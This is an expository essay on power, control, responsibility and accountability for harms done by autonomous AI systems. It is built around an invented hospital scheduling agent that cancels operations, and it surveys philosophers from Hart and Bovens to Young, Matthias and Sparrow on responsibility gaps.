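# Power over AI and accountability for what it does

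## What power, control, responsibility and accountability mean

Governments, companies and armies hand a growing share of their work to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. When such a system does harm, people usually dispute who should answer for it, and they rarely have equal power. Long before artificial intelligence, moral philosophers argued about blame, lawyers about compensation, and scholars of government about how to make officials explain themselves. Writers in all these fields use power, control, responsibility and accountability loosely, so an invented case helps to tell them apart.

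Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, an autonomous system that is built on an AI model and uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, to run its operating theatres. One Friday night the agent receives a forecast that intensive care will run short of beds. In four minutes it cancels 31 operations, choosing the patients who are easiest to rebook, and texts them. One of them is a woman whose tumour spreads during the six extra weeks she waits.

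Several parties were involved in those four minutes. The developer is the software company that trained the model and built the agent. Its engineers had seen in testing that the agent first cancelled patients who were easy to rebook. They did no more than put a warning deep in the manual, because they expected a doctor to approve every cancellation. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. Its director of operations had switched off the approval step to save staff time, and he had never opened the manual. The operator, the person who watches the system at work, is a coordinator on the night shift. She has a stop button, but the cancellations appear on her screen only after the texts have gone out. The 31 patients are affected persons, because the agent's actions affect them, and none of them chose it. A health regulator can demand the hospital's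 documents and fine it.

### The senses of responsibility

A newspaper could call any of these parties "responsible" and mean something different each time. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of the word: role, cause, capacity and liability. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role). He drank every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship (cause). Doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for his actions (capacity). The courts held him responsible for what had happened, in both criminal and civil proceedings (liability). Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*.

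Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" broadly, so if two friends go climbing and agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role responsibility for the trip. He suspected that the word "responsibility" suits duties that need care over time better than it suits a single order to pick up litter. The coordinator's duty to watch over the theatre list is of this kind, as is the hospital's duty to care for its patients. A software company's role towards patients it never meets is less obvious.

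Causal responsibility means only having brought about the harm, and things can have it as well as people, as when the captain blamed the winter storms. In the hospital, the agent is causally responsible for the cancellations, but so are the bed shortage and the director's decision about the approval step. Boxer notes that in Hart's usage, "he was responsible", said of a living person, usually refers to a cause, while "he is responsible" refers to liability.

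Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* describes capacity responsibility as the ability to reason and to understand and control one's own behaviour. Most adults have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, people generally take animals and very young children to lack it, though a toddler can still cause an accident. In this respect, the scheduling agent looks much more like the toddler than like the coordinator.

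A party with liability responsibility must pay, be punished or at least give an explanation. This responsibility can be moral or legal, and the law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing wrong. Johnson gives the example of a company that must pay compensation for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Lawyers call this strict liability, and a court could apply it to the developer without asking whether its engineers had been careless.

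Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argued that Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg put too much emphasis on blame and penalties. He thought these rest on a more basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. On this view, someone who attributes an act to a muscle spasm has not explained herself in this sense, because the spasm was never her reason for doing anything. Similarly, if the patient asks why she lost her operation and a clerk replies that the computer cancelled it, she has learned a cause but not a reason, and she may want a reason more than she wants anyone punished.

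### When someone deserves blame

Contributing to a harm is not enough to make a person blameworthy. In Johnson's account, people are typically blameworthy when they were able to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and so caused the harm. A driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash may deserve no blame.

Philosophers usually say a person must meet two conditions to be blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition concerns whether she acted freely, with adequate control over what she did. The knowledge condition concerns whether she was aware of what she was doing, its likely consequences and what made it wrong. Some philosophers add that she must have believed she had an alternative.

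In the hospital case, different people met different conditions. The director had control over the approval step but did not know how the agent chose patients. The engineers knew how it chose patients but did not know that the hospital had removed the approval step. The coordinator learned everything too late to use her button. Some philosophers think cases like this can leave a responsibility gap, a harm that someone seemingly should be responsible for, although nobody meets the conditions.

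But the director's ignorance may not excuse him. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button in a gym, believing it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. If John threw away the operating booklet unread when he started the job, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him. Holly Smith called such a step a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant of the wrong they go on to do. Leaving a manual unread plausibly counts as one.

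Philosophers disagree about how far back blame can be traced. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised, at the time, that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not, we have to look for an earlier act that he knew to be wrong, and there may not be one. On this view, much everyday blame is mistaken. Opponents answer that it is enough if the person held the relevant belief in the back of her mind, or could reasonably have foreseen the result. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed her mind that evening. As Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me?*, Hart similarly based legal responsibility for negligence on a person's capacity to do what the law required. Zimmerman's opponents also object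 that if only conscious wrongdoing counted, people could escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. That objection seems even stronger for organisations, because they can arrange who reads what.

So far this section has discussed backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who is to blame for something that has already happened or who must repair it. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. On the Monday after the cancellations, somebody has a duty to ring the patients and restore the approval step, and that duty can fall on a manager who had no part in Friday night. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, the political theorists Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes agree that blame is only one of the forms of responsibility that matter to the study of power. They also recognise political responsibility for outcomes to which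 many people contributed, even if none of them was at fault. A regulator that takes this view can order the hospital to change its system before anyone has worked out who was to blame.

A few philosophers go further and justify blame itself by its future effects. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible amounts to asking where a punishment or reward would be effective. The encyclopedia's entry on moral responsibility records a well-known difficulty with this approach. In exceptional cases, the approach can give a reason to treat someone as guilty when everybody knows they are innocent. Disciplining the coordinator might make every other coordinator in the country more watchful, but it would still be unfair to her.

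### Accountability as a relation

Accountability means having to answer to someone, which a responsible person may never have to do. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, follows other scholars in tracing the word to the England of William I, who in 1085 required his property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Subjects then accounted to the king, whereas today the word mostly refers to citizens calling the authorities to account.

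Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a "dustbin" for good intentions, and he defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He divides the process into three stages. In the information stage, the actor reports what it did and why. In the debate stage, the forum questions whether the report is adequate and the conduct legitimate. In the last stage, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Scholars disagree about whether the last stage belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because he argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never imposed, separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

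The definition excludes many things that organisations call accountability. If the hospital publishes its cancellation figures on a website, it is being transparent, but no particular forum has to read them and the hospital does not have to answer questions about them. If it consulted patients before buying the agent, that was participation, which comes before the decision, whereas accountability in this sense comes after the conduct. A hearing at which the regulator questions the director and can fine the hospital qualifies.

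Bovens lists political forums such as parliaments, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and social groups such as charities and associations of clients. He doubts that social groups are always full forums, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. A forum need not have appointed the actor. A court, for example, can call a minister to account. Each forum applies its own criteria, so the same conduct can satisfy one and fail another. A judge might find that the hospital broke no law, while a medical tribunal condemns the doctors who let a program choose patients by how easy they were to rebook.

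Someone can therefore be responsible without being accountable. Suppose the hospital's report to the regulator describes a "system error" and leaves out the approval step. The director is still just as blameworthy, but no forum knows to question him.

People can also be held to account for things they neither controlled nor knew about, sometimes by design. Suppose the hospital's chief executive took up her post the week after the cancellations. She appears before a parliamentary committee, apologises and resigns, and so goes through every stage of Bovens's process. He calls this hierarchical accountability: in dealings with the outside world, the person at the top takes all the blame and the rank and file do not appear. This lets the forum avoid the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a part. Forums can also hold the organisation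 as a whole to account, for instance by fining the hospital. Bovens thinks it morally far better to judge each person by his or her own contribution, but to do so a forum must first find out who did what.

Who ought to answer for what an autonomous system does is therefore a separate question from who actually answers for it. The first calls for moral and legal argument and the second for evidence, which may show that the parties who control the system also influence whether a forum ever learns of the harm.

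### Power, and how it differs from control

Classic definitions treat power as something one party holds over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. An older tradition treats power as ability. Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin notes that the word is related to the French and Latin verbs for being able. The agent gives the hospital both the power to rearrange a weekend's surgery in four minutes and power over 31 people who would rather have kept their appointments.

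Theorists disagree about how deep this distinction goes. Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that both phrases describe the same social facts and mark two aspects of a single concept. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) recounts Peter Morriss's defence of the distinction against her. In the hospital, a single act involves both, which fits Pansardi's view. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, still gives a practical reason to keep both phrases. When AI increases people's power to do things, for example by giving some of a professional's expertise to people who cannot afford to hire one, the main concerns are whether everyone gets a fair share and whether some will use it for harm. Power over people raises a further problem, because whoever holds it shapes other people's lives, sometimes without having to answer to them, a condition that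 political philosophers call domination.

In his dialogue with Hayward, Lukes argues that agents can have power they never exercise and power whose effects they do not intend, and that the effects of power can come from a failure to act. The regulator that could have inspected the hospital's software but never did had power over what happened on Friday night. So power, in the sense relevant to accountability, is the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes that matter to others, whether or not its holder uses it.

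Lazar suggests three measures of how much a power matters. Degree is the size of the effect one party can have on another, which can be a matter of life and death. Scope is how much of a person's life the power reaches. Concentration is how many people it covers, and other things equal, Lazar finds more concentrated power more worrying. The hospital's power over the woman with the tumour is high in degree and narrow in scope. The developer's power looks slight in any one hospital, where the director chooses the settings. But if the company sells the same agent to 200 hospitals, the way the agent ranks patients affects waiting lists across the country, and a small change in its software could reschedule thousands of operations.

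Control is narrower than power. It is the ability to set, monitor, correct or stop what a particular system does. A health minister who sets the hospital's budget has great power over its patients but no control over the agent. The coordinator has a little control and almost no power, since her button works only on actions the agent has not yet taken. Bovens uses "control" more broadly, to mean every way of directing someone's conduct, including orders, financial incentives and laws. He counts accountability as only one form of control, because orders and incentives work without anyone having to explain anything.

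According to Lazar, designers or deployers who keep effective control of an automated system hold the power, and the system is their tool. When the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their control, he thinks the system itself may exercise power. His rough test is whether it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. He adds that passing this test does not make a system a moral agent, so it could in principle hold power over people and still not be something that can be blamed. The scheduling agent comes close to passing during the four minutes when nobody could have stepped in. Over any longer period it fails, because the director could have restored the approval step on any working day and the developer could have changed how the agent ranked patients.

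## Why having power over an outcome can make someone responsible for it

If the hospital's director of operations could have restored the approval step and did not, it seems natural that he should answer for what followed. The popular idea that with power comes responsibility rests on several arguments, which support different conclusions. In some, power is a sign of who contributed to a harm. In others, the ability to help is enough to create a duty to help, even for someone who contributed nothing to the harm.

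### What we want to know when we ask who has power

The political philosopher Peter Morriss argued that people need a concept of power in three contexts, as Lukes explains in his 2008 dialogue with Hayward. In practical contexts, we want to know what we and other people are able to do; Brian Barry remarked, for example, that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, we want to know whom to hold responsible for outcomes that affect others. In evaluative contexts, we judge whole social systems by how free they leave citizens from the power of others and how far citizens can meet their own needs.

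These purposes lead to different people in the hospital. The daughter of the woman with the tumour wants the operation rebooked, so she needs to find the clerk who can do that. A tribunal looking for someone to blame would question the director rather than the clerk. A parliamentary committee might ask whether one company's ranking method should affect waiting lists in 200 hospitals, and it could condemn that arrangement even if everyone involved had behaved well.

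Lukes concentrates on the moral purpose and adds a political one, calling people to account for problems they could help to solve. In his view, saying who has power over an outcome is partly a way of assigning responsibility for it. His example is the shortage of decent housing for poor and Black residents in older American cities. Landlords who refuse Black tenants are obviously responsible, and so are officials who break the law. But he also includes honest officials who make routine decisions and could have made a difference. They count as powerful to the extent that they fail to deal with problems they could remedy, including those they do not recognise as problems. If only deliberate acts counted, an official who let a housing scheme lapse would not be responsible for the result.

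Lukes limits this by treating power as two-way, so that someone has power only when she could either act or not act. A person so constrained that she could not have done otherwise only passes on the effects of the constraint. For four minutes, the hospital's night coordinator could not have acted otherwise, whereas the director had months when he could have.

The two-way test also prevents a circular argument. Lukes describes the powerful as those we can hold responsible for significant outcomes. If this were our only test of power, we could not use the director's power as a reason to hold him responsible, because we would have to decide he was responsible before calling him powerful. We can avoid this by first asking whether he could have made a difference, and only then whether he should have.

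People may not agree on whether someone could have acted. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained the slow federal response by saying that under the Constitution, state and local officials are the first responders. Meanwhile Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes concludes that what counts as being unable to act is partly a matter of judgement, on which the people involved and outside observers will disagree. If the hospital's director says that budget rules forced him to remove the approval step, it would help to know what directors elsewhere did under the same rules.

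### Harms that nobody in particular chose

Hayward thinks this approach leaves out some of the worst constraints on people's lives, and she uses the same housing example to show why. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the US Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing. Less than two percent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The officials who ran the programme fit Lukes's description of the powerful. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but much of the pattern remained. White families owned homes whose value depended on existing boundaries, and each suburb controlled its own land use and spent its taxes on its own residents. Few people would blame a family for moving to a suburb with better schools. But when thousands of families do, the city loses the tax revenue it needs for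 the people who stay.

People created these constraints, and other people could change them, for instance by limiting what suburbs may decide alone. Hayward therefore objects to a definition of power that excludes such constraints from the start. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she proposes judging power relations by how far they enable the people they affect to help shape them. By this standard, we can condemn an arrangement without identifying anyone to blame for it.

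The hospital case could easily become one of hers. Suppose each hospital cuts intensive-care beds to stay within its budget and prefers software that produces few complaints. The developer therefore keeps a ranking that cancels the patients who are easiest to rebook. After a year, the patients who have waited longest nationwide are retired people who live alone and answer texts promptly. None of the people involved wanted that result, and each can point to someone else's constraints. The dialogue takes its title from a similar scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who is about to flatten his home. The driver says his orders come from the bank, and the bank's orders come from the East, so maybe there is nobody to shoot.

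Lukes replies that people can study and fight such arrangements without calling them power. He also worries that talk of structures helps powerful people "blame the system". After Hurricane Katrina, *Time* called the disaster a "system failure" on its cover, which he takes to imply that everyone and no one was responsible. Hayward accepts that this can happen but points out that looking only for culprits also provides an excuse. A defender of segregated cities could say that since no bad person designed the pattern, nobody needs to change it.

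Lukes and Hayward still agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept political responsibility, which requires no fault, but they assign it to slightly different people. Lukes stresses office and opportunity, so a politician who did nothing to cause a problem may have to solve it. Hayward stresses contribution, so people whose actions helped to produce an unjust relation must try to understand it and change it. In the hospital case, Lukes would look first to the health minister, even one who took office last week, while Hayward would also expect something of the 200 hospitals that bought the software. A reader could reject Hayward's use of the word "power" and still accept both duties.

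### Technology, dependence and the duty to put things right

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in English in 1984) that modern technology had changed what people are responsible for. In his view, earlier ethics dealt mainly with people who lived near one another at the same time, because human action seldom reached further. Because modern technology can damage the natural world and the lives of people not yet born, Jonas held that responsibility must reach as far as the power does. His model was a parent's responsibility for a newborn child, who is helpless and can offer nothing in return. He also thought people with such power have a duty to work out its distant effects and to take the bad forecasts seriously.

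Jonas's argument applies well to a developer whose software ranks patients in 200 hospitals, most of which its engineers have never visited. It is less useful for dividing duties between the developer and each hospital, because Jonas was mainly concerned with what humanity does collectively.

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, gave an answer that is easier to apply to particular relationships. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that if someone's interests are especially vulnerable to your choices, you have a special responsibility to protect them. He thought this explained duties to children, clients and patients better than promises or contracts do. The woman with the tumour never agreed to terms with the director, but whether she is treated in time depends heavily on him, and on Goodin's view that is enough to give him a special responsibility to protect her interests.

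Goodin also distinguished responsibilities from duties. According to Young (2004), in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, he thought a duty requires someone to perform particular actions, while a responsibility requires her to bring about a particular result. A director who reports the incident on the correct form has done his duty, but he has not met his responsibility if the woman still has no date for surgery. Goodin's related idea of "task responsibility" ties such results to a person's position, and it may require her to make up for colleagues who neglect their own tasks. This protects patients, but conscientious people can end up doing the work of careless ones.

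David Miller starts with a person who needs help and asks who has a duty to provide it, which he calls remedial responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists six connections that can give someone this duty. A party may be morally responsible for the person's condition, or responsible for the outcome in a weaker sense, roughly that the harm can fairly be attributed to it even if it did nothing blameworthy. It may simply have been a cause. It may also have benefited, be able to help, or share ties of community with the person.

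The hospital's director is a good candidate for moral responsibility. The hospital benefited, because removing the approval step saved it money. A hospital across town with empty operating theatres is connected to the cancellations only because it could take some of the patients. Under Miller's approach, we can ask that hospital to help without suggesting that it did anything wrong. But the list alone does not establish which connection matters most, and each of the six could identify a different party.

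Philosophers face the same choice when they discuss who should pay for climate change. The encyclopedia describes proposals to charge those who polluted, those who benefited from pollution or those who can afford to pay. Each has critics. For example, whether someone benefits is often outside their control, and some philosophers think being able to pay is a poor reason for having to. The last objection applies to the hospital across town too. Its managers could fairly ask why running their theatres well should leave them with another hospital's patients. Still, it seems reasonable to ask them to operate on the urgent cases now and send the bill to whoever caused the problem.

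### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) tries to explain why consumers might have responsibilities towards the people who sew their clothes in distant factories. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought goods through a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used several factories and also sent work to people's homes. J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner in such a chain could say that he would go bankrupt if he raised wages, and he might be right.

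Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. We look for a party that caused the harm and, except in cases of strict liability, had enough control and knowledge to be held responsible. Then we blame it or demand compensation. Young wanted to keep this model for factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers, and for governments that ignore their own labour laws. She thought it inadequate for structural injustice, in which institutions together expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation while giving others opportunities. Such injustice can result from many people pursuing ordinary goals and following accepted rules.

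For these cases, she proposed the social connection model, on which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. Finding one party guilty does not release the others from this responsibility, which concerns the future more than the past. The participants share it and can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper who refuses to buy a shirt changes nothing in the factory. Young also used the model to question conditions that the liability model takes as normal. An inquiry into the cancelled operations would usually ask who departed from normal practice, but Young would want it to ask whether a hospital should normally run intensive care with no beds to spare.

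People who share a responsibility need not all do the same amount. *Global Justice* describes four parameters Young suggested for working out what each should do.

- **Power.** People should concentrate on processes that they have more capacity to change. The developer can alter the ranking, and the minister can pay for beds.
- **Privilege.** Those who can absorb costs more easily can be expected to do more. A senior surgeon risks less than the night coordinator by complaining in public.
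- **Interest.** Those who suffer from an injustice have a strong interest in ending it, and Young thought this gave them responsibilities too, such as speaking out, though not at extraordinary cost. The 31 patients know what a six-week delay is like.
- **Collective ability.** Existing organisations can act sooner than scattered individuals. A doctors' union or a patients' association already has members and meetings.

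Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli think Young gave up on the liability model too quickly. In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013), they argue that holding one party liable does not release any other. If Alice and Helen each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down Tony's house, both are liable even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. Similarly, a factory owner's liability for a dangerous workshop does not excuse the companies that demand ever lower prices from her. They also suspect that Young overlooked some ordinary culprits. In her fictional example of Sandy, a single mother at risk of homelessness, no landlord or estate agent does anything notably wrong. But politicians decided how much to spend on social housing, and Barry and Ferracioli would hold them responsible. The shortage of intensive-care beds may also result from political decisions about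 spending.

Barry and Ferracioli have three objections to Young's social connection model. If it considers only what people can do now, someone who ignored the problem for years has no greater duty than someone who has just heard of it. It also seems unfair, because a country that wasted its money on weapons could ask more careful countries to bear most of the cost of improving working conditions. Finally, it gives people a reason to wait, since they lose nothing by doing so. Young could answer that we should hold people to account for failing in their political responsibility. Barry and Ferracioli reply that this would bring her close to the liability model.

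Young holds that everyone who takes part in an unjust process has this responsibility, and that no one else does. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr objects that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient. He borrows Maeve McKeown's example of teenage girls whose parents sell them to brothels in Thailand. People who have no part in this trade but could reduce it without sacrificing much seem to have a responsibility to do so, just as a bystander has a responsibility to save a drowning child. Similarly, activists against the rhino horn trade do not usually buy rhino horn, but it would be strange to tell them that they are mistaken in thinking they have a duty to act.

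McKeown's reply that the global economy connects everyone to everyone is a weak explanation, because it implies that a person owes something to the girls because she buys bread at a supermarket. Gunnemyr also imagines a community of scientists who are completely cut off from the global economy and have an invention that would make clothing factories safer. They too seem to have a responsibility to share it.

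The girls' case shows that taking part in a process is not sufficient for responsibility to change it. Some of their captors lock them up and would seriously hurt them if they refused to work. To say that they are failing in a responsibility to change the system would be close to blaming the victims. Young's defence was that people have discretion over how to meet such responsibilities, but these girls have no options to choose from. Gunnemyr distinguishes the girls, who have an excuse, from a garment worker who could safely join a union but would then earn too little to feed her family. The worker has a real responsibility, but her duty to her family outweighs it.

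He also finds a tension within the model. All four of Young's parameters measure people's capacity to change things, so capacity largely determines what each person should do, yet it plays no part in determining who is responsible. On Gunnemyr's alternative, which is close to Miller's list, people may have these responsibilities because they caused the injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, can reduce it, or have ties to its victims. Participants usually meet at least one of these conditions, which would explain why taking part had seemed to be what matters.

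Gunnemyr's examples make it hard to keep participation as a strict condition of responsibility. But Young wanted that condition because she rejected the view, which she associated with Peter Singer, that everyone must relieve suffering wherever it occurs until they begin to suffer themselves. Critics find that view too demanding, and the same problem returns once capacity alone can create a duty. Gunnemyr limits the duty by requiring only what people can do without unreasonable sacrifice, and by letting other duties outweigh it. Someone who caused the injustice should plausibly accept a greater sacrifice than a bystander.

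### What the accounts imply for the hospital

The accounts would differ about a researcher in another country who has no connection to the hospital or the software company. While reading a public manual, she notices how the agent chooses patients, and she could warn all 200 hospitals by email.

| Account | Who is responsible | For what | Where it differs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukes | The director, the developer and the regulator, if each could have acted otherwise | The harm, including what they neither intended nor noticed | The bed shortage is an effect of power only so far as identifiable people could have prevented it |
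| Hayward | The same parties, and all whose ordinary decisions maintain the shortage | Understanding and changing the arrangement | The shortage is itself a matter of power |
| Jonas | Mainly the developer, because its technology reaches so far | Foreseeing and preventing distant harm | Gives little help in dividing duties |
| Goodin | Chiefly the hospital, on which the patients depend | Getting each patient treated in time | The hospital must act even if the developer was at fault |
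| Miller | Anyone with one of the six connections, including the hospital across town | Helping the patients now | Includes parties that had no part in the harm |
| Young | Everyone taking part in the process, including the patients | Joining with others to change it | Leaves out the researcher |
| The liability model, as Barry and Ferracioli defend it | Those who contributed and could have learned of a remedy without great cost | Bearing the cost of a remedy | Past failures count against a party |

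Nearly every account gives the developer some responsibility, but for different reasons, so a defence that works against one may fail against another. For example, the company might show that its engineers were not careless and still have to change the ranking, because nobody else can. For the researcher, Miller and Gunnemyr seem to give the better answer. Sending an email would take her almost no effort, and most people would think badly of her if she closed the manual and said it was not her hospital.

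The accounts also suit different timescales. The woman with the tumour needs surgery this week, and Goodin and Miller help most with that. Young and Hayward are more useful for explaining why the same thing happens every winter.

### Power without knowledge

Holding the powerful responsible seems least fair when they did not know what they were doing. Lukes holds officials responsible even for problems that they do not see as problems, but Barry and Ferracioli would release people from responsibility if they cannot obtain the relevant information. There is a similar dispute about climate change. Critics say it is unfair to make countries pay for greenhouse gases they emitted before 1990, when it was not widely known that these could change the climate. Others, including Henry Shue, reply that a country can be liable for harm without being morally to blame for it.

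The developer's ignorance of the missing approval step is likewise a reason not to blame it for Friday night, but a much weaker reason not to ask it to correct the ranking on Monday. Whether it deserves blame also depends on how easily it could have found out. If the software sends usage data back to the developer, an engineer could have checked the approval settings of all 200 hospitals in an afternoon. But if each hospital runs its own isolated copy, the developer may have had no practical way of knowing without asking.

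People with more power can still be excused for not knowing something, but the excuse must meet a higher standard. A company that can affect thousands of operations should put more effort into finding out what its software does than a clinic that uses it twice a month. The most useful information may come from people with very little power. Gunnemyr quotes Young's view that victims know the most about the harms they suffer, and that outsiders who act without them may do new damage. Young also cites research on employer-funded factory inspections, which found that schemes without real worker involvement were often ineffective or even harmful. In the hospital, the coordinator and the patients would probably notice a bad pattern of cancellations long before the company's engineers did.

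### Power that someone should not have

Suppose the developer won its 200 contracts by hiding its test results from the hospitals. It should never have had this power, but it would be absurd if the fraud released it from responsibility, because it is still the only party that can change the ranking by Monday. Similarly, a hijacker who has taken over a ship has a duty to steer it away from the rocks, though doing so does not give him the right to command it.

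A purely forward-looking account has trouble with this example, because an honest company and a fraudulent one with the same software have the same capacity to fix it. That capacity can't explain why the fraudulent company should also pay for the delay or why the hospitals may replace it. Miller's list and the liability model can, since both take account of how the harm came about. A purely forward-looking account also has trouble with a hospital that dismissed its software staff to save money and now has little power over the agent. If responsibility depended only on present power, the hospital would have escaped responsibility by making itself helpless. Like the gym attendant who threw away the booklet, the hospital should answer for its earlier choice.

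### Whether responsibility gives the powerful a licence

Holding powerful people responsible can also increase their power. If the developer must answer for everything its agent does in 200 hospitals, it can reasonably ask for the means to prevent harm. It might want permanent remote access, the patients' records and the right to overrule a doctor who changes the settings. Together, these would give the company far more control over hospitals than it had on the night of the cancellations.

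Lukes applies this reasoning to Hurricane Katrina. He suggests, in a rhetorical question, that officials in strategic positions had an overwhelming responsibility to bypass formal legal rules as the waters rose. This argument is dangerous, even if it is appealing while people are drowning, because any powerful party can claim to face an emergency and may sincerely believe it. Goodin's account carries the same danger, because someone who must achieve a result, and may choose how, can treat legal limits as obstacles.

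A duty to bring about a result does not include permission to use every means. Gunnemyr's example of an ordinary responsibility is a parent's duty to see that his children learn to swim. The parent may choose when and how they learn, but may not throw them off a pier. Young's requirement of collective action also limits the means, because participants must persuade one another in public and cannot simply impose a remedy. Hayward would ask whether the people affected can help shape what the powerful do for them. This is close to Philip Pettit's concern that even well-meaning people with power can dominate others if they do not have to answer to them.

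Sometimes the developer can meet its responsibility by giving up control. It could publish how the agent ranks patients, let each hospital change the ranking, and prevent anyone from removing the approval step without a doctor's consent. If the developer needs more access, for example to detect dangerous settings, the hospitals could grant it for a fixed period, and the regulator could inspect how the developer uses it.

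## Whether autonomous systems leave harms for which nobody is responsible

An inquiry into the hospital's 31 cancelled operations could find fault with the director, who never opened the manual, and with the engineers, who buried their warning in it. Some philosophers expect autonomous systems to cause harm even when nobody has made such a mistake.

Suppose the engineers had tested the agent thoroughly, the director had read the whole manual, and the hospital's senior doctors had agreed to let the agent work without approval. During its first winter, the agent learns from its own results that patients who answer texts within a minute are the easiest to move, and it starts cancelling them first. Nobody told it to do this or noticed that it had. The woman with the tumour answers her texts promptly, so she is among those it cancels first. In this version of the case, it is much harder to say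 whom she could blame.

### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe how they will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Occasionally nobody is responsible, for example if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society then bears the loss.

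Matthias then imagined a vehicle that steers itself and remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that his algorithm was sound, and that the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
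2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control everything they do.
3. Human supervision cannot always restore this control, because some machines work too fast or have better information than the supervisor.
4. So for some of what these machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias used lifts to show why prediction fails. Software that learns by trial and error can adapt when a week-long conference brings crowds to the 34th floor, but it has to make mistakes to learn. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but Matthias thought this would not establish who was responsible for that particular wait. To show why supervision fails, he described a program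 that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert could check every diagnosis.

The claim about prediction fits systems that keep learning in use. Many current AI models don't, because their developers fix the parameters before release and can therefore test exactly what they sell. But *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) notes that writers now worry at least as much about how opaque and complex these systems are as about learning. An opaque system can surprise its developers even if it has stopped learning.

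Matthias wrote in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He called this a different point, but many of his critics think it is the main one.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a more drastic conclusion about war. In his example, an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no error and has reasons for what it does. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

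1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon if we typically cannot justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible, because his orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because we cannot punish it.
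5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow based his opening claim, that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, on respect for the enemy. He thought that if nobody will answer for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He accepted that nobody may be responsible for some accidental deaths, so his argument concerns weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

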